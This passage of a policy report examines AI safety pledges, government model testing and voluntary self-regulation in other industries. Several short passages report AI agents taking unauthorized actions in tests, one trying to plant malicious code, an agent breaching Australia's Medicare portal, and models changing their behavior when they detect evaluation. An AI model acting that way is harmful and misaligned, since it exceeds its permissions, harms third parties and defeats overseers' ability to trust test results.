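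The framework may inform officials well and still give the public no way to hold a developer or the government to account. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that some details should stay classified, but argues that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Publishing the criteria would make it harder for officials to favor one company, and harder for a rejected company to claim favoritism.

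### Access that a company can refuse

Britain's institute does similar work with much more money. The Center's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That puts the British figure at roughly $80 million. The Center did about 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, or about two a month. At that pace, $10 million a year would allow around $400,000 for each, even if the Center spent nothing on standards, research or foreign models.

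Testing AI agents takes a lot of work, so funding matters. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step. There is still no standard process for this.

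Developers can make up some of the shortfall. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised the government significant computing power for testing and research, and technical staff to work with government evaluators. This would let the Center run tests it otherwise wouldn't have the resources for. It would also make the Center depend on a company it is supposed to judge, and the company could withdraw the help.

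The British institute has a larger budget but still no right to see models. Ticong (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute could still find problems later, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported that AI agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Of the 19 actions, 17 involved the previous model, Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and the model's behavior, paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its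 monitoring.

There is no direct evidence that Anthropic excluded the British institute for publishing an embarrassing result. The company had a legitimate reason to be more careful about outside tests, and it was offering Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organizations. But that restriction doesn't fully explain the exclusion, because the institute had tested Mythos 5 under a similar one. The institute had no power to require access, whatever Anthropic's reason for withholding it.

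The refusal was temporary. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK institute described testing a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Rost notes that some recent models adjust their behavior when they detect a test, so a good result may not predict what a model does in ordinary use.

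American testers have no stronger right to access under their agreements. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, but which models qualify is open to argument. The government has shown that it can pressure a reluctant company by other means, but this is not a dependable right to examine a model, because officials have to know that a model is worrying before they can apply the pressure.

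Officials also can't learn from pre-release testing what happens after release. In June 2026, the same month the Center was evaluating GPT-5.6, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

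A test might have shown that the agent was capable of such a breach, but Australia could have learned that it had happened only from someone who knew about it. NIST's description of the Center's agreements mentions information-sharing but not a duty to report incidents, and Executive Order 14409 doesn't create one. The October 2026 incident practices call for developers to notify the government, but they are voluntary too.

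## Whether companies keep the promises they make to governments

The fourth condition for effective oversight is that developers follow voluntary safety practices even when doing so is expensive. Most of NIST's own AI standards are unfinished, so they don't yet provide evidence of whether this condition holds. But since 2023 leading AI companies have made several rounds of public safety promises to governments, with no penalty for breaking them. Their behavior since then is some of the best evidence of how far voluntary agreements bind them.

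### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House about their most powerful generative models. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect model weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy) and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-made images and audio, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. They said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

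In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. Two researchers scored every company independently, using only what the company itself had made public by December 31, 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the other 117.

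On average, companies satisfied 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI satisfied the most, with 25 (83%), and Apple the fewest, with four (13%). Average scores varied even more between the eight commitments than between companies.

| 2023 commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
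| Red teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The top figure overstates the companies' performance, because the researchers gave full marks to those that don't make image or audio models. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

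The paper is also inconsistent about its lowest average, for protecting model weights. Its summary gives 17% and lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but its detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. Either figure is the lowest of the eight, and the overall average still rounds to 53%.

One of the 30 indicators concerns the Consortium. The companies had promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards, so Wang and colleagues checked whether each company belonged to one. All 16 companies earned the point because they were members of the Consortium. They had kept this promise, but joining requires little of a company, and this one point made up a quarter of Apple's total score.

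Wang and colleagues had a separate indicator for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. They gave no credit for the Consortium because it wasn't clear that members shared such information there. Seven companies passed, mostly through an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. The researchers also found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through the Consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator on sharing information with government, because of their testing agreements with the Center. On this evidence, the Center's agreements did more than the Consortium to get information to officials.

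### What the 2023 scores leave open

A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have done something to keep it. The companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. For the other seven, zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might guard its model weights carefully but say little about it, since a detailed description of its defenses could help a thief.

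This excuse has limits, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to pass two of the three indicators on model weights, so other companies could probably say more without much danger. It also doesn't explain the low score on rewards for reporting flaws. Companies that offer these rewards have good reason to advertise them, since outsiders can't respond to a reward they haven't heard of.

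The method could also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

Some companies had published accounts of how they kept the commitments, and the researchers disagreed with parts of them. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its program that rewards people for finding security flaws, but got no point because it had not said the program covered its AI systems.

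It is hard to say who was right, because the White House never defined what would be enough to meet the commitments. Between the July and September signings, their scope also changed from models more powerful than any yet released to models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without signing. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would surely have done anyway to attract customers. If a company passed 16 indicators but would have passed 15 of them without the pledge, the pledge accounts for only one, yet the company still scores 53%. Measuring the pledge's effect would require scores from before July 2023 or from similar companies that never signed.

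The differences between indicators are more informative than the average. Fifteen of the 16 companies reported capabilities and listed uses they considered inappropriate. But only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority, for example by including those teams' assessments in the pre-launch process. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming covered all the risks named in the commitments.

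This is roughly what we would expect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where companies do the things that take little effort or money and skip the more demanding ones. Secrecy could also explain some of this pattern, though, because companies have more reason to keep quiet about internal controls than about what their products can do.

### Whether collaboration made the difference

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in July 2023 to work on the safety of frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Supporters of convening could take this as a sign that companies working together on safety keep more of their promises.

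The scoring produces a little of this gap, because membership in the Forum earned a company points for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a body that shares information on risks. Dropping those two indicators for all 16 companies narrows the gap only from 34 percentage points to 30, so most of it must have another explanation.

The members probably differed from the other companies before they joined. They include some of the richest companies and the best-known AI developers, so they can afford to test their models and write up the results. The commitments probably also suited them better. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments more closely. Cohere or Stability AI might therefore not have scored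 much higher even if they had joined.

The Forum may still have helped. It has published technical reports partly meant to help companies carry out voluntary commitments. A fairer test would compare Amazon's and Meta's scores before and after they joined, but Wang and colleagues scored each company only once.

### The Seoul commitments

The second round of promises was easier to check. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do at given risk levels.

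The signatories also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds (quoted in Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). As written, this promise is much stronger than anything in the 2023 commitments, because it could require a company to give up its most valuable product.

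Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By March 2025, METR (2025) counted 12 companies with frameworks: those three and Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

The other eight signatories had not kept the promise by December 2025, according to the count Zhang and colleagues cite. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two, IBM summarized its existing practices but did not address severe risks in a framework, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. A 2026 revision of a study by the nonprofit SaferAI still counted 12 published frameworks, so 60% of the signatories had kept the promise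 and the total had not risen in about a year.

This is better evidence for the supporters than the 2023 scores because it allows a before-and-after comparison. The number of frameworks rose from three to 12 in ten months, and the Seoul pledge probably contributed. It may not explain the whole increase, because the European Union was drafting its code of practice for general-purpose models during the same months, and a company that expected to need a framework in Europe had a reason to write one anyway.

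### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company that publishes a weak framework has still kept the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, SaferAI, 2025) scored the contents of all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scale for each criterion ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

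The table shows these results beside the 2023 scores. The two columns measure different things, so a company with 80% in one and 34% in the other didn't necessarily get worse.

| Company | Evidence of keeping 2023 commitments | Strength of safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| G42 | Did not sign | 24% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% |
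| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Magic | Did not sign | 11% |
| Naver | Did not sign | 10% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The median framework scored 18%. One of the weakest areas was risk tolerance, meaning the greatest risk a company is willing to accept, where every company scored below 25%. A company could meet the basic criterion by stating, for example, what amount of economic damage from cyberattacks or number of deaths from a chemical weapon it would find unacceptable, or even by describing a scenario it would not accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

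A company can't show that it kept the Seoul promise to stop at an intolerable risk if it never said clearly what would be intolerable. In its first draft on misuse, NIST addressed this problem by asking developers to define thresholds, but it dropped the request from the second draft.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like a dedicated risk executive, and seven of the 12 companies did not mention internal audit.

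These results count against the idea that companies readily learn good practice from one another. Other developers can appoint a risk officer without a scientific breakthrough, and they could read how Anthropic had done so. But some companies had published their frameworks only recently and may improve them.

The low scores also reflect a demanding benchmark. Nuclear operators developed their practices over decades, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some of the methods AI companies would need don't exist yet. The study also covers only what the frameworks contain, so the scores don't reflect safeguards a company keeps private or whether it follows its own framework.

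The ranking also warrants some caution. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. Other assessments that also consider safety research and published test results rank Google DeepMind above Meta.

### Promises broken and withdrawn

xAI had committed in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. It published one in August. By then anyone worried about the model had lost the chance to read the results before the public could use it.

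xAI's thresholds also changed. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and the final version, released that August, removed them. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. A company that keeps its threshold has to explain what it will do when a model crosses it, whereas xAI no longer had that threshold to explain.

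Anthropic's case is more important because its framework scored highest in the study. In February 2026, after the assessment closed, the company dropped its commitment to pause development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic cited collective action problems.

Anthropic's argument is serious, and is essentially the Prisoner's Dilemma. But if Anthropic is right, such promises are least dependable when competition is strongest, which is when the public most needs them. METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for AI's potential catastrophic risks. He was concerned that without clear thresholds, risk could rise gradually without any single step prompting anyone to stop.

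Giving up the promise to pause does not necessarily mean that Anthropic will release a dangerous model. Its six-week delay in November 2026 suggests that it was still willing to make some sacrifices. But outsiders can no longer cite a commitment that requires such a pause.

Changes like this can also spread. Under their frameworks, several companies judge a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without violating their own policies. Stelling and colleagues found several commitments that had weakened over time without a clear justification, and recommended that companies publish a log of changes with reasons. A log would make weakened commitments easier to notice, though it wouldn't prevent them.

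### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the latest set of American promises on September 29, 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Each company agrees to four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into systems.
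2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the safeguards work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the process, receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, which is close to what NIST created the Consortium to do.

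Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. The heads of Microsoft and AMD, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and Palantir executives attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Apple did not attend, Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* reported.

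The most notable companies missing from the accord are Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop large models and signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments. Both are also among the six companies with the best scores for keeping the 2023 promises. The accord does include xAI, which never made those promises.

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), citing Semafor and Politico, says that Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated a draft before the meeting. Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text. So a company that the accord is supposed to restrain largely wrote its terms. This may have made it easier for other companies to sign, but it gives outsiders reason to examine what the text leaves out.

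The accord set no penalties or deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding". On December 3 his administration's AI task force met the six companies, and the White House announced the first deadlines. The table lists the deadlines reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), along with what an outsider could check.

| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check |
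|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces a team, but not how much power it has |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names one |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
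| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Very little, unless the company reports on the meeting |

Wang and colleagues, who studied the 2023 commitments, recommended that future pledges be precise enough for everyone to know what counts as keeping them. They also recommended that pledges fit each company's role in the industry and that the public be able to verify them. These criteria are useful for judging the accord.

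The accord has become more precise since September. Companies promise to hire an external auditor by December 31, which is easier to verify than a promise to advance safety research. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. One company could ask its auditor to attack its models for months while another asked for a review of its paperwork, and both would have kept the promise. The last deadline is looser still, because the companies only "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

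The accord also fits its signatories somewhat better than the 2023 commitments did, since it deals with frontier models and all six companies develop AI models. But its terms are the same for all of them. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, agrees to the same four layers as OpenAI, and none of those layers covers who buys the chips.

Verification is the weakest part of the accord. The text suggests that customers and the public will have confidence in the technology, but under the four layers the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. That committee could receive a damning report, fix only some of the problems and tell nobody. The auditors' independence will also depend on who chooses and pays them. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report on their actions six months after making a commitment. For this accord, that would be the end of March 2027, but none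 of the announced deadlines requires such a report.

### The Paris Call

Soon afterwards, on November 9, 2026, Microsoft did sign a different pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, seven other companies and six countries, including France and Canada. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reported that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

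An agreement to share alerts could help prevent delays like the one after the Medicare breach in Australia. But neither the US nor the Australian government can rely on the phrase "where appropriate" to get a particular model tested, because the developer can always argue that testing it wasn't appropriate.

### Whether pledges lead to something stronger

The best defense of these pledges is that they spread good practice until lawmakers are ready to require it. The history of safety frameworks supports this. Anthropic published the first one, which it worked on with METR, in September 2023. The Seoul commitments made such frameworks something governments expected, and a dozen companies had tried them by March 2025. In September 2025, California enacted a law requiring large developers to publish and follow them. Zhang and colleagues report that the frameworks also informed rules in New York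 and the European Union.

Lawmakers could hardly have written those requirements so quickly if no company had shown what a framework looked like. Anderljung and colleagues hoped self-regulation would work this way when they called it an important first step. This defense is much stronger for the Seoul commitments than for the 2023 ones, which were too vague for legislators to copy.

The practice of publishing a safety framework spread easily among AI companies, but the more demanding contents, such as clear limits on acceptable risk, mostly did not. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause. A law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks can have the same weakness, because companies can make compliance easier by promising less.

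The defense also assumes that pledges don't delay the laws they are supposed to prepare for. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. Officials who believe the company has acted may feel less urgency to legislate. There is no direct evidence that the 2023 commitments had this effect. Senate Majority Leader John Thune responded to the 2026 accord by saying that Congress would eventually need to legislate on AI safety. According to the accord itself, it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

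In 2023 the companies described their promises as a stopgap until regulation arrived. The promises included internal and external testing and a program to guard against insiders stealing models. More than three years later there is still no comprehensive federal AI law, and six companies have until the end of December 2026 to hire an outside auditor.

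## What voluntary programs achieved in other industries

Older industries offer better evidence on voluntary programs than AI does, because AI companies have been making safety promises to governments only since 2023 and there is no good comparison with similar companies that promised nothing. Researchers have measured whether chemical makers and other polluters that joined voluntary programs improved more than comparable businesses that stayed out. No such comparison exists for nuclear power, where every US plant takes part, but documents show in detail how one program dealt with a failing member.

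The overall record is discouraging. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) reviews earlier research and reports that most studies found little connection between joining a voluntary program and performing better. The exceptions it cites were programs with monitoring and certification.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favorable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most of the public didn't distinguish one company from another, so an accident at a careless company hurt careful companies too. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade group, created a program called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

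The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much pollution a company had to cut. King and Lenox (2000) pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

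King and Lenox tested the program with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally release, and measured how far each facility's releases were above or below that level.

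Companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same line of business. Once they joined, they improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully claim great progress. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry sped up.

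This doesn't prove that the program slowed its members down. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on little data, because only the few companies that joined or left after 1990 could affect the result. King and Lenox also offered a more favorable interpretation, in which Responsible Care helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. But neither that result nor this interpretation gives much reason to think that joining made a company cleaner.

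In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that companies choose whether to join. If the companies struggling most to cut pollution joined to get help, a simple comparison would make the program look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrusted the production figures that King and Lenox used, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

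Their solution relied on the fact that a company joins as a whole. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. That makes its plant in Louisiana more likely to end up in the program, but the pressure in New Jersey does not directly change pollution in Louisiana. Differences in the pressure on companies' other plants therefore helped them separate the program's effect from companies' reasons for joining. The method assumes that engineers in Louisiana learn nothing useful from the New Jersey cleanup, which seems doubtful. If they do learn something, the program would probably look better than it really was.

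The 2013 version of the study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Plants in the program released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside it. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals more than three years of that decline. An earlier draft found no average benefit, and found an increase in pollution only in some versions of the analysis. The lack of a benefit is therefore better established than the size of the harm.

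Until 2002 the program did not require outside certification, and the association relied only on a chief executive's signature. The new requirement should make it harder for a company to adopt the codes without following them. The data in both studies end before the change, so they can't show whether certification reduced pollution. Also, certifiers can check only what a code requires. If it sets no limit on pollution, a dirty plant with good procedures may still pass. The auditors promised under the White House accord could have the same problem, since they have no common test to apply.

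### Companies that report their own violations

The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy requires more of participants. A company that finds it has broken environmental law can get a lower fine by reporting and correcting the violation. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004), the EPA cuts the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation by 75%, or by more if the company found the problem through regular self-audits. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm don't qualify.

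Toffel and Short saw reporting your own violations to a regulator as a useful signal because it may bring more inspectors, which gives a company with a lot to hide reason to keep quiet. Joining a program that the EPA advertises as "free, voluntary, flexible" reveals much less, since any company can easily do it. By this reasoning, membership in the NIST Consortium is also a weak signal.

Toffel and Short compared 688 facilities that had reported their own violations with about 19,300 that had not. They matched each reporting facility with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They then tracked inspections and pollution events, meaning toxic releases outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank.

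| Change after self-reporting, relative to matched facilities | Clean recent record | Recent violations |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution events | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, not statistically significant |
| Inspections | 23% fewer | No significant change |

A facility had a clean record if regulators had cited no violations and taken no enforcement action against it in the year it reported or the two years before. Across both groups, pollution events fell by 20%, or about 0.35, from an average of 1.7 a year.

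The facilities that promised to police themselves improved, and the regulator could spend its time elsewhere, which is good evidence for a voluntary program. In a later published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that the improvement justified the lighter enforcement. But managers who report a violation may already have decided to run a cleaner plant, and matching on past records can't detect that. Facilities also report their own pollution events, and those that see fewer inspectors might report less carefully.

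The program also operates within a system of compulsory law. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), a related study of facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, examined when companies followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. They were more likely to do so when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

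A plausible explanation for the different findings on threats and surveillance is that a company making a promise under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, while regular inspections give it a reason to keep working after it has promised. Ruvinsky adds in *Virtue or Else*, an article about the study, that activists can provide some of this surveillance. They can do so only if they can see what the company is doing.

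Companies also seem to self-report mostly minor problems. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations that companies reported with those the EPA found on its own, and found that the reported ones were more likely to involve paperwork and less likely to involve emissions. A government that relied on AI companies to report their own failures might likewise hear about late documentation more often than about a dangerous model.

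### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

Nuclear power is the favorite example among supporters of self-regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the companies that ran US reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) transcript, an INPO representative later told the commission that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation". INPO was supposed to aim higher than the legal minimum.

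INPO's main tool is inspection, and its inspectors include staff from other plants. By 2011 it was inspecting every two years the 104 reactors run by 26 utilities, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO rates each plant and gives the results to the utility's chief executive in person. The rating also affects what the plant pays the industry's collective insurer, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems.

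Reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Running time measures reliability, which is only indirectly related to safety, and INPO was not the only change in those three decades. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries, nearly every company joins a program at about the same time, which leaves no outsiders to compare them with.

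Claims Journal credits the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to chief executives and tough private reviews rather than to federal authority. King and Lenox gave more credit to the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They drew on the work of Joseph Rees, who studied INPO and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to close.

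The troubles at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant partly owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company, help show how much INPO could do alone. Most of this chronology comes from a letter by INPO's president, Zack Pate, which Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded to the NRC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and warns the utility's leaders |
| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant its lowest rating |
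| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the rating one step |
| March 31, 1987 | The NRC orders a shutdown after reports of operators sleeping on shift |
| September 1987 | INPO returns the plant to the lowest rating |
| January 11, 1988 | Pate tells a committee of the utility's board that its corporate managers are responsible |
| February 3, 1988 | Austin resigns |

INPO warned the utility for more than two years before the shutdown, and the NRC met with it privately in 1986, but neither effort solved the problem. The shutdown came after General Electric engineers, whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional, reported the problem to the NRC. The engineers had told the utility's managers first, but nothing improved.

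INPO's inspectors had recognized weak supervision and low standards, but not how serious the problems were. In December 1987 the utility refused to let INPO see the interviews from its internal investigation. Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts, and INPO got to read them three days later. One account described everyone in the control room asleep at once.

INPO's contribution was clearer after the shutdown. The utility had disciplined operators and the plant manager, but Pate told the board committee that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable for the failure. He called the operators' conduct an embarrassment "to the industry and to the nation". He also asked the utility to give his letter to the NRC, the plant's other owners and its insurer. The insurer had made access to INPO's reports a condition of coverage.

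Austin resigned about three weeks later, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. A letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) shows that the utility had a different chief executive by August. INPO probably helped force these changes. But by the time Austin left, the shutdown had reportedly cost the utility $58 million, and the NRC could keep the plant closed. INPO had been criticizing the same leaders since 1984, but they kept their jobs until the regulator acted.

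### What separated success from failure

The table lists four features that help explain why these programs had such different results and shows how far each one holds for frontier AI in the United States.

| Feature | Responsible Care before 2002 | EPA self-policing | INPO | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credible regulator behind the program | Not for the program's codes | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
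| Checks by outsiders | No | Government inspectors | Inspectors from INPO and other plants | By agreement, with more auditors promised |
| Expulsion or penalties | Expulsion possible but not used | Fines | Higher insurance costs and referral to the NRC | Few predictable ones |
| Shared exposure to one company's accident | Yes | Not a central part of the program | Very strong | Probably |

Shared exposure was not enough for the chemical industry. King and Lenox suggested this was because Bhopal had threatened the industry's reputation, which a trade association can defend by changing what people think instead of what companies do. They also argued that membership can act as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike.

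The evidence for the importance of a regulator is stronger. Both of the more successful programs had a regulator, and Short and Toffel measured its effect directly. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the national commission on the disaster similarly concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) that the offshore drilling industry would not adequately reduce the risk of accidents without effective government oversight. The commission also thought government oversight wouldn't be enough on its own, and wanted companies to police one another as a supplement.

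AI developers don't yet have a regulator like the NRC, although some states have begun to pass laws. The government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that it can impose a heavy penalty, but companies can't easily prepare for one without knowing what triggers it. Short and Toffel's results favor steady surveillance over explicit threats. That summer the government made a forceful threat, but the Center had little money for surveillance.

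INPO also complicates the case for publishing everything. Its reviews were private, but each utility's insurer could see them and INPO could take them to the NRC. Secrecy did less harm because people with power over the utility could learn the results. The White House accord would be much closer to INPO's arrangement if its signatories had to send their auditors' reports to an insurer and a government agency as well as to their own boards.

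Penalties from other companies are harder to arrange. King and Lenox noted that antitrust law often limits how far members of an industry group can punish one another. Expulsion hurts only if membership is valuable, and a developer that lost its place in the Consortium could still train and sell the same models. This is another reason for a regulator or insurer to impose the penalty.

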